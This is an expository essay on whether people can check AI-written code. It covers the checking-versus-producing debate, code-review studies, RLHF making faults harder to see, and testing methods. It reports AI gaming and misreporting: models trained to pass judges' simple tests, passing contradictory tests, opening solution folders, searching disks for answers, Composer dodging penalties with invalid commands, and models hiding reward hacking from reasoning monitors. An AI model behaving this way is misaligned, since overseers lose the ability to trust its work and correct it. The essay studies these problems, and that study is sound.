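In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general claim. He uses objects in his house as examples, including his keyboard, desk, chair and refrigerator. He believes that if he studied almost any of them closely, he would find a defect that makes his life worse and he would gladly have paid to avoid. He missed these defects when he bought them because he did not know what to pay attention to. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle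 without noticing, and the soreness comes much later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers do not notice. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI systems to get bad work for the same reason.

Some readers of Wentworth's essay objected that he had answered a different claim. A chair with hidden defects shows that checking can be hard, they said, but testing a chair is still much easier than building one. Wentworth replied that buyers can easily check some properties of a chair, but not all the ones that matter to them. He argued that a single property of an AI system is enough to cause trouble if people's survival depends on it and they cannot check it.

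Part of the dispute is about mathematics. Roughly, a problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Wentworth points out that this is a poor basis for a general rule that checking is easier than producing, because problems are in NP only if their solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it stops.

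Christiano answers that an overseer does not have to judge every possible program. If she cannot tell whether a program will stop, she can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that measuring it would take special instruments, she can ask for a taller pile.

Sending work back is a sensible policy, but it lowers *a*, the rate at which she accepts right programs, as well as *f*, the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. If the best solutions all rest on ideas she cannot follow, she will have to do without them.

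It also works less well against an author who is trying to fool her, because such an author will look for a program that seems obviously fine but is not. Christiano agrees that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But he says that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, and that other AI systems can point flaws out. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, also argues in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code but find it much easier to judge whether a bug that a model has pointed out is real.

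Confirming a reported flaw does not rule out others. If an overseer has each reported flaw fixed until her AI helper finds nothing more, she can be no more confident in the program than she is in the helper. Christiano has challenged his critics to produce software with a flaw that people cannot recognize even after someone shows it to them. Wentworth replies that the lack of examples proves little, because people would rarely notice such a flaw if it existed.

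Much of the disagreement comes from the word "easier". It compares checking and producing for the same person, but in oversight a more capable party does the producing. Checking therefore has to be easier by enough to make up for the overseer's lesser ability, and that depends on what she has to check. It may be easy enough for the arithmetic in the bill-splitting program but not for the security of a payment system. *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that people can evaluate some kinds of AI safety research more easily than others.

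Braz and colleagues' experiment partly supports each side. Reviewers without instructions failed because they were attending to the wrong things, much as Wentworth would expect. A few words about where to look then helped them a great deal, as Christiano and Leike would expect. But the researchers could give that hint only because they already knew the problem concerned security.

### What the beginners add

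The studies of beginners count against the simple claim that checking is easier than producing. McCracken's students could not write programs, and a large minority of the Leeds group's students could not read them. Someone who doesn't know enough to produce something may also not know enough to check it, at least by reading.

Beginners do much better when something else finds the fault. The Auckland students, who had a failed test to work from, repaired planted bugs far more often than MacNeil and colleagues' students found them by reading code. The comparison is loose, but it supports Leike's point and suggests that even weak overseers can benefit from good criticism.

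These results cannot settle the dispute, because a teacher could explain the faults to a first-year student in a minute. Christiano and Wentworth disagree about faults that an overseer would not think to ask about, or would not recognize even after an explanation. An experimenter could reproduce the first kind by hiding a security flaw in a program and asking beginners only whether the program works. The second kind is harder to reproduce, because the experimenter must understand a fault that the participant cannot.

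### Where the overseer is worse off than the student

Zi and colleagues' students each read five short functions. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study averaged 2.75 hours on programs of about 230 lines, or a little over 80 lines an hour, and still missed half the faults. Educated Guesswork, a blog about internet security, ridicules the idea of users protecting themselves by reading an application's source code, because any nontrivial program has hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. At 80 lines an hour, 100,000 lines would take 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work.

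Reviewers usually read only what has changed, which is much shorter than the whole program. But a change can be correct by itself and still break a part of the program that the reviewer has not opened. A student reading a ten-line function doesn't have this problem, because everything that matters fits on one screen. Even in the small programs that Basili and Selby used, code readers found fewer than half of the faults that arose where one part relied on another, though they found more of them than the testers did.

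A large amount of code may also hurt experts more than novices. According to Wang and colleagues, experienced developers like to inspect the code in detail, while novices rely more on plain-language explanations and visible results. Detailed inspection is the first of these habits to become impossible as the amount of code grows.

The students also knew that there might be bugs, and half of their programs had one. An overseer who has approved fifty correct changes in a row has less reason to expect a fault in the next. Any fault is also likely to be harder to find than those in these experiments, because a capable AI system that tests its own work will already have removed the obvious ones. If training has rewarded the system for getting judges' approval, the remaining faults may be the kinds judges tend to overlook.

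## What happens when a model is trained to win its judges' approval?

Training an AI system on people's judgments can favor the faults that people miss, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. In the beginner studies, by contrast, nobody chose the faults for their ability to deceive.

### How training on approval works

The standard way to train a model to win people's approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. The first model then produces many outputs, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

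Training makes a model produce fewer programs with faults that raters notice, because those programs score badly. It doesn't discourage faults that raters miss, since a program with one of these scores as well as a correct one. When correct programs are hard to write, making faults less visible may be an easier way to raise the model's score than removing them.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct programs, 10% of programs with an obvious fault and 90% of those with a subtle one. Suppose training then turns 20 obvious faults in every 100 programs into subtle ones.

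| | Right | Obvious fault | Subtle fault | Programs accepted | False acceptance rate (*f*) | Wrong share of what she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66 | 30% | 18% |
| After training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 82 | 70% | 34% |

Approval has risen by 16 points, but no more programs are correct than before. The reviewer still spots each kind of fault as well as before, yet *f* has more than doubled. The false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the author. A rate measured on accidental mistakes may be much too low for a model trained on the verdicts of similar reviewers.

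### Ten students with a way to run the code

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real judges. Half of their study used questions about long stories, and the other half used programming. For the programming half, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model by today's standards, on contest-style problems from the APPS collection. Each problem had a description and, on average, 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all.

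Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute for one. Evaluators in their pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The substitute therefore rewarded a program for passing the problem's two simplest tests, defined as the two the model could already pass most often. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between human verdicts and true correctness (0.49).

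Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For each program, they had ten minutes, a description of the problem, and an interface for writing and running their own tests. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9.

After the training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the model was barely more accurate. The share of their verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs before the training and 47.9% after it.

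The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The error rate rose for nine of the ten, though with so few judges the increase only just reached statistical significance.

Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more branches and loops and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job). Students who could not follow the logic relied more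 heavily on tests, which the training had prepared the model to pass.

The model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a line, when tickets cost 25 rubles and each person pays with a note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The untrained model's program looked up the notes of the two previous customers without checking that those customers existed, and students spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no mistake that was so easy to spot, and it passed all five tests that a student ran.

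These judges were far better able to judge code than the beginners Zi and colleagues studied. They knew the language, had a specification and could run the program. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs, because a few simple tests leave most inputs untried and the model had learned to get simple inputs right.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The model's reward came from two tests per problem rather than from human approval. The tests resembled what the students would check, but a reward model trained on real verdicts might have favored other faults. A developer who had all 34 tests would normally use them all. As a comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing every test and had people judge programs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. On the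 programming problems, the judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better. The damage in the main experiment therefore came largely from the mismatch between what was rewarded and what was correct, and reinforcement learning does not have to make code misleading.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs in the half of the study about stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the stories at all. When the researchers fixed these bugs and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the gaming disappeared.

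The programming half has a milder form of the same problem. The software cut off the description in 30–35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without these faults. The model from the comparison run misled people far less, although Wen and colleagues presumably trained it under the same limits. This is some evidence that the limits do not explain the whole effect. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is reasonable evidence that such training can produce a model that misleads judges who run the code, but the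 18-point effect is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

### Gaming the tests

Developers now train coding models mostly by testing the code they write. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a model receives a copy of a real software project and a description of a problem, and its reward depends on whether its repair passes hidden tests. This avoids the weaknesses of human raters, but a model can pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may find the answer in files that the developer forgot to remove.

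Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four recent models on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks in which the tests contradict the specification, so no program can satisfy both. In the bill-splitting program, for example, the specification might require the shares to add up to $100 while a test demands three shares of $33.33. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 passed the contradictory tests in 78–100% of the tasks. An overseer who looked only at the test results would have accepted all of these programs, though every one violated its specification. A human programmer might also treat a test as the more exact statement of what her client wants, but she would be expected to mention the conflict.

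The same four models cheated in at most 2% of cases on EvilGenie, another set of tasks designed to measure reward hacking. The rate depends heavily on how researchers design the tasks, so no single figure can describe how often current models cheat on tests.

Roth and colleagues gave the model access to a folder containing the solution and the tests in 89 coding tasks, and recorded whether it opened the files. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended ways of solving the task reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% with an explicit instruction not to read the folder. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because developers cannot forbid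 a trick they do not know about.

The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder described the contents but did not forbid using them, so a model that opened the files had not necessarily disobeyed. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them. Such disclosure lets an overseer decide whether to accept the result.

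Gui tested whether models would search for an answer that was not there. He took 20 hard tasks from large projects such as Linux, removed every later version of the code and blocked internet access. Nearly every model searched anyway, first in the project's recorded history, then in the storage where deleted versions can survive, and finally across the rest of the disk. Gui believes models learned this from training tasks that leaked their answers. Some of the searches may have been innocent. His most severe category includes listing the installed software libraries, which an engineer might do while fixing a broken installation script.

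Gui found more gaming on harder tasks, and so did Roth and colleagues. This is bad for oversight because people are least able to check the hardest tasks themselves.

### Learning from real users

Composer, a model in the coding tool Cursor, learns more directly from people's approval. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a comparison of two versions, the newer one's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

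Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The company had been discarding cases where the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

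Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the judges are real people who need their software to work. That is true of failures users notice while their reactions still count towards the reward. Most users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If a program stores passwords insecurely, its owner may be happy with it for a year, and during that time the code will count as a success in training. The two measures of improvement cannot show whether the code got better, because edits would also stay in place more often if their faults had become harder to see.

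### Watching how the model reached its answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can examine that reasoning as well as the code. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second AI model read this reasoning during coding tasks. They found that this can detect reward hacking far better than watching only the first model's actions and outputs, even when the second model is weaker.

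Developers can lose this advantage if they train a model based on what its reasoning contains. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), Baker and colleagues found that penalizing reward hacking in this way only teaches models to hide it. Anyone who judged the training by reading the model's reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

The same problem can arise when a mathematical check replaces human judgment. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* concerns models that write programs along with proofs for a computer to check, and warns that a model can learn to get the checker's approval without writing provably correct code. Its remedy is a separate audit of the finished work, which can overrule the checker.

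### Training a model to be checkable

If training can make a model's mistakes harder to see, it might also make them easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

They first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. Its answers improved, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. A reward for true correctness did little harm in Wen and colleagues' comparison run, but the students in that study could run a program they did not understand. These judges had to follow an argument, and the reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow it.

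Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether a solution is correct and stands in for a less capable overseer. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role an incorrect solution that convinces it.

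In the next round, a new verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions that fooled the last one, so the prover has to find subtler errors each round to succeed.

The prover must do more than convince the verifier to earn a reward. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
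|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Above average | +*v* | −*v* |
| Incorrect | Above average | −*v* | +*v* |
| Either | Average or below | −1 | −1 |

Approval training lacks the minus sign in the second row, so a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a convincing right one. With the minus sign, the helpful prover gets a larger penalty for a more convincing wrong answer. The developer can apply this penalty only because she knows the right answer.

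The method aims for completeness and soundness, which correspond to the two rates in the earlier formula. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, which requires *a* to be close to 1. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to fool it, so *f* must be close to 0 in the worst case, not just on average. No experiment can try every possible attack, so Kirchner and colleagues measured soundness by how much training a new sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier. The amount of training needed generally grew from round to round.

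People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the rounds went on, although the verifier was the only judge in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed, people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell. If that result holds, errors that fool a small model also tend to fool people, which makes the small model a useful substitute for human judges.

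A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Training worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause of the instability, but they suspect that a verifier below some level of ability cannot check the work at all. An overseer who knows too little might be in the same position, however hard the author tries to be clear.

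### The cost of being clear

The helpful prover wrote checkable solutions but solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest that a separate model could avoid it by rewriting finished solutions to make them checkable.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used one model to solve the problem and a second, the "translator", to turn the solution into a form that a small verifier can check. The translator was meant to keep the solver's final answer and did so 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the original method reached 22.3%, but Kim and Lee note that the model in that version could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap.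 They did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

Neither experiment involved code. In mathematics, checking that a translator has kept the answer is easy, because it only requires comparing two final answers. Two programs can agree on every input anyone has tried and differ on the next, so the program an overseer runs may behave differently from the clear translation she approved. She could run the translation instead, but it might be slower or contain new faults. The need for known answers also matters more for code, because a developer can train on problems that have thorough tests, but an overseer most needs clear code where no such tests exist. Kirchner and colleagues did not study whether the clarity would carry over to those cases.

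The nearest equivalent for programming is *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), in which one model alternates between writing programs and writing tests that could expose their errors. This may improve both the programs and the tests, but it does not reward readable code. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) comes closer to that by adding a reward for qualities such as being easy to maintain.

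Models can game such rewards too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes an experiment in which a model rewarded for quality alone produced empty code or nothing but comments. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score. Wen and colleagues used the number of helper functions as a sign of readability, but it would become unreliable if developers rewarded models for it. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that trained a code-writing model using a reward model with criteria for readability and maintainability, then measured the result independently. A direct test would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with a model trained against a sneaky opponent and count how many wrong programs the students still accepted.

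## Can an overseer judge a program by running it?

One problem that Zi and colleagues gave their students called for a function named reverseWords, which should reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list alphabetically. One faulty version does both steps correctly but then reverses every word again. A comment labels each of the three steps, so a reader could easily think the extra reversal was intended.

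An overseer can quickly reject this code by running it, without reading it. Given the list "ab", "ca", a correct function reverses each word to get "ba", "ac", then sorts them and returns "ac", "ba". The faulty function returns "ca", "ab". Those are the original words in a different order, so anyone who wanted reversed words can see that the result is wrong.

The choice of input matters, though. "Noon" and "level" read the same in both directions, so the correct function and the faulty one both return "level", "noon". An overseer who tried only palindromes would approve the faulty function. Someone who runs a program doesn't have to read its code, but she must still find an input that exposes the fault and recognize that the output is wrong.

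### Recognizing a wrong output

Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) summarizes a problem they have studied for decades, which is that many programs have no convenient oracle, so checking an output means redoing the program's job. That is easy when the job is reversing two short words but laborious when it is calculating a payroll for 3,000 employees. It may be impossible when the job is forecasting river levels, since people usually want a program for that because they can't do it themselves.

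People do not always have to produce the right output, however. Sometimes they only have to recognize it. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, compared the two with 15 programmers, eleven of whom had more than five years' experience with Python. For each of three tasks, the programmers received five candidate functions. One was correct, and an AI model had written the four faulty ones. The programmers had 15 minutes to find the correct function and could run all five. Each programmer did one task in each of three ways:

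- With no further help, they chose correctly 40% of the time.
- When a tool proposed two tests, such as "this input should give 0", and they only had to say whether each was right, they chose correctly 84% of the time.
- When the tool supplied only the inputs and they had to give the outputs themselves, they chose correctly 64% of the time. With so few people, this was not significantly better than no help.

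After each answer, the tool removed the functions that contradicted it. This left three or four functions instead of five, which makes guessing easier but cannot explain a rise from 40% to 84%. The programmers without help could have written the same tests but often didn't. On one task, a programmer who chose wrongly had not run any of the functions, and two others had written tests, but none exposed the fault. On another task, two programmers tested only the functions they already favored.

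One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every programmer agreed when the tool proposed 0, but half of them said 3 when they had to supply the answer, presumably because they noticed the gap in the middle of the list and forgot the one at the start. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed to 3 if the tool had proposed it. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, but an overseer who only has to agree may accept a wrong answer that looks plausible.

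The tool treated every answer as final, so a mistaken answer removed every function that conflicted with it, including the correct one. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test when they are unsure.

### Asking about the inputs that matter

A method called APEL instead treats each answer as evidence, and it also chooses the inputs itself. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which is meant for people who cannot read the programs at all. The programs were database queries written in the language SQL. A query is a short program that answers a question such as "How old is the youngest person?" from the tables in a database.

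For each question, APEL works as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate queries. Zhong and colleagues used an early OpenAI model named Codex, not the coding agent that now has that name, and sampled up to 4,000 queries per question. They grouped queries that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases and kept the 16 most common groups. The share of the sample that fell into a group became its starting probability, or prior.
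2. The computer searches for a small database on which the candidates disagree. It generates many large random databases, picks the most informative one, and deletes records a few at a time while trying to keep it informative, until no more than 30 are left.
3. A person sees the question, the small database and up to six different outputs, and picks the right output or "none of the above". She never sees a query.
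4. The computer raises the probability of the candidates that gave the output she picked and lowers that of the others. It then looks for another database, and stops after three questions or once one candidate's probability exceeds 90%.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the method with the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets." One candidate program lists the first names of all cat owners and all dog owners and returns the names that appear in both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake, but it shows up in a tiny database that contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The program returns "Alice" although neither student has both pets, and a person who knows no SQL can see that this is wrong.

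A test database is informative to the extent that the person's answer should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is right. This uncertainty is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*), where *s* runs over the candidates. It is zero when one candidate is certain and largest when all are equally likely. A database on which every candidate gives the same output is uninformative, however large it is.

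The update in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If *r* is the person's answer, the new probability of candidate *s* is

*p*(*s* | *r*) = *p*(*s*) × *p*(*r* | *s*) / Σ *p*(*s′*) × *p*(*r* | *s′*)

where *p*(*r* | *s*) is the chance that she would give this answer if *s* were the right program, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose there are two candidates with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, they give different outputs, and the person picks the right output 90% of the time. She picks the output of the second.

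| Candidate | Prior | Chance of her answer if this candidate is right | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The second candidate's new probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. The first candidate is now unlikely but not ruled out, so a later answer can raise its probability again if this one was a mistake. The same answer changes the probabilities less when the person is less reliable. If she were right 72% of the time, the average in Zhong and colleagues' study, the second candidate would rise only to 0.63, and a second such answer would raise it to 0.82.

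### How well non-programmers chose

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video, the students worked on 240 questions from Spider, a public collection of questions for which database experts had written SQL queries. On average, between two and three students worked on each Spider question. Each student typically answered one or two multiple-choice questions about it, using databases of about eight records.

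The table shows how often each method arrived at a correct query, grouped by Spider's difficulty ratings. The last column shows how often at least one of the 16 candidates was correct, which is the best APEL could have done.

| Difficulty | Codex's first choice | Students using APEL | Spider's experts | Correct query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
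| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students' choices beat Codex's own by the most when the queries were hard but not extremely hard. Codex was already right most of the time on easy questions, and on the hardest ones its candidates often didn't include the correct query.

The tie with the experts is less impressive than it sounds. The experts had written their queries without a list of candidates to choose from, and had favored short, plausible queries that models of the time could easily learn. A quarter of their queries were wrong by the standard Zhong and colleagues used. For example, the expert query for "Who is the youngest person?" returned a single name even when several people were equally young.

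That standard also came partly from APEL. Two members of the team answered all the questions through the same interface, resolved their disagreements by discussion, and corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries. Like the students, they could have missed an error that never showed up on a small test database. However, they kept the expert's version wherever the question was ambiguous, and the researcher responsible for Spider endorsed the corrections. The comparison with Codex is more reliable because Codex and the students chose from the same candidates.

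### What the method needs

APEL can find a correct program only if one is already on its list of candidates. For 12% of the questions, the list had no correct program, and these questions account for about half of APEL's failures. APEL's probabilities do not reveal this problem, because they always add up to 1 across the candidates, and one candidate ranks highest even when all of them are wrong. A probability of 0.86 therefore shows that a candidate is much more likely than its rivals, not that it is probably correct. APEL helps an overseer choose between programs, but the overseer still needs some reason to think that one of them is correct.

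The candidates must also disagree. If every program the model writes ignores the possibility that two people share the lowest age, all 16 candidates will make the same mistake, and the search will never produce a database with such a tie. A stronger model is more likely to include a correct program among the candidates, but this method still can't detect a mistake that all of them share.

Finally, the person must be able to recognize the right output. Small databases usually made that possible, but not always. One question required students to add 170,115 and 50,456. Another asked how many friends Kyle had, in a database where two students were named Kyle. Students could not settle that question by checking the output carefully, because the request was unclear.

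In a simulation where the person always answered correctly, one small, well-chosen database led to the right query 81% of the time, compared with 86% for one of Spider's own databases, which averaged over 33,000 records. Using up to three small databases raised the figure to 91%. A person could also work out the correct answer from the small databases, which no one could do with 33,000 records.

Zhong and colleagues applied the method only to SQL and, in simulation, to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. For both, a computer can generate inputs at random and compare the outputs. An online shop or a tax program takes a sequence of actions as input and produces changes on many screens, so finding a simple sequence that makes two versions behave differently is much harder.

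### How many tests are enough?

An overseer with only one program to judge can't compare it with others, but she can run it on many inputs and look for failures. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of the inputs it will receive in use, and she tests it on *n* inputs drawn at random from the same mix. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

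| The program fails on | Missed by 5 tests | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 59% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1 input in 100 | 95% | 37% | almost never |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 99.5% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 input in a million | 99.9995% | 99.99% | 99% |

The first column is the most realistic for a person working by hand, though real evaluators do worse because they tend to write simple tests. The last row matters for software with many users. A program that fails once in a million uses will probably pass 10,000 tests, but if people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

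The same arithmetic applies to APEL's first step. Zhong and colleagues treated two queries as the same if they returned the same results on 1,000 random databases. Two queries whose results differ on one database in a thousand have a 37% chance of being treated as the same, and nobody would then be asked to choose between them.

To have a 99% chance of catching a fault, an overseer needs roughly 4.6 / *p* tests, which is 4.6 million for a fault that occurs once in a million inputs. A computer may run that many quickly. The difficulty is the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right. A computer can detect a crash by itself, but not a plausible number that is wrong. If a person has to check the outputs at ten seconds each, the work will take more than six years full-time.

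People also overlook visible errors. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment missed about 30% of the faults that appeared in their test output. If an overseer notices only 70% of wrong outputs, a fault that affects 1% of inputs has a 50% chance of going unnoticed in 100 tests, compared with 37% if the overseer notices every wrong output.

Choosing inputs well helps far more than adding tests. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on programs that do several things at once, gives the example of a fault that appears in 1% of runs. A tester needs 458 runs to be 99% confident of seeing it. If a test aimed at the fault makes it appear in 30% of runs, 13 runs are enough. But someone has to suspect the fault before aiming a test at it, and an overseer who cannot read the code has to base her suspicions on what she knows about the task.

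The inputs she chooses can also be worse than random ones. The bill-splitting program loses a cent or two whenever the total in cents does not divide evenly. With three diners, that happens for two bills out of three, so three random bills would miss the fault only about 4% of the time. But people like round numbers, and someone who tries $30, $60 and $90 will miss it. Letting a computer pick some of the inputs guards against this habit, as long as she can still judge the results.

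*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a failed test proves a program can fail, but not that it fails more often than the user can tolerate. The paper describes a method for proving limits on the failure rate. That rate may be all that matters for a program that calculates restaurant bills, but if a program warns pilots of high ground, engineers will want to fix the fault and then know how often the repaired version still fails.

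### Faults that ordinary use does not show

All this arithmetic assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the program will later receive, which may not hold even with thousands of tests. If the bill program makes a mistake on only one date in the year, an overseer who tries 10,000 bills with different amounts in one afternoon will probably miss it, because all the tests use the same date.

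The assumption fails when someone attacks the program. An attacker will look for a harmful input and send it on purpose, even if no honest user would ever type it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from compressed archives. It handles ordinary archives correctly, but a specially made archive can write files outside the intended folder.

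Wu and colleagues measured how often AI systems leave such openings. They collected 150 security flaws from real software. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and asked an AI agent to write it again. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

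The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. For every agent, roughly two-thirds or more of the working programs were insecure, and an overseer who accepted any program that worked would have accepted all of these insecure ones.

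These figures do not describe AI-written software in general, because Wu and colleagues built every task around a place where a flaw had already occurred and preferred difficult cases. The agents also had one attempt each and nobody to remind them about security. But many users give no such reminder, and even allowing for the difficult tasks, the gap between working code and secure code is far too wide to treat functional tests as a safeguard.

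The hidden security tests also ran the program: they carried out the attack and checked the result. Running a program can therefore expose a security flaw if someone knows what to try. Five security specialists with at least three years' experience in industry wrote these tests. An overseer who lacks their knowledge will not gain it by running the program more often.

Other faults are visible but easy to miss. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe an online shop where a customer enters a discount code and the page shows "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. To see how common such failures are, they had three AI systems each build four web applications in four stages, and compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and from every system.

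Some of these failures appeared only after a particular sequence of steps. In the image galleries, users could mark favorite pictures, but the programs stored each picture's position instead of the picture itself, so the wrong pictures could appear as favorites after a reload. Someone who marked a picture and saw the star, but didn't reload, would have missed the error. Other failures broke something that had worked before. A scheduling application had a rule that a speaker could appear only once, but lost it when a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot. All three AI systems made this mistake. An overseer would catch it only by repeating her old checks after every change, even checks that seem unrelated to the change.

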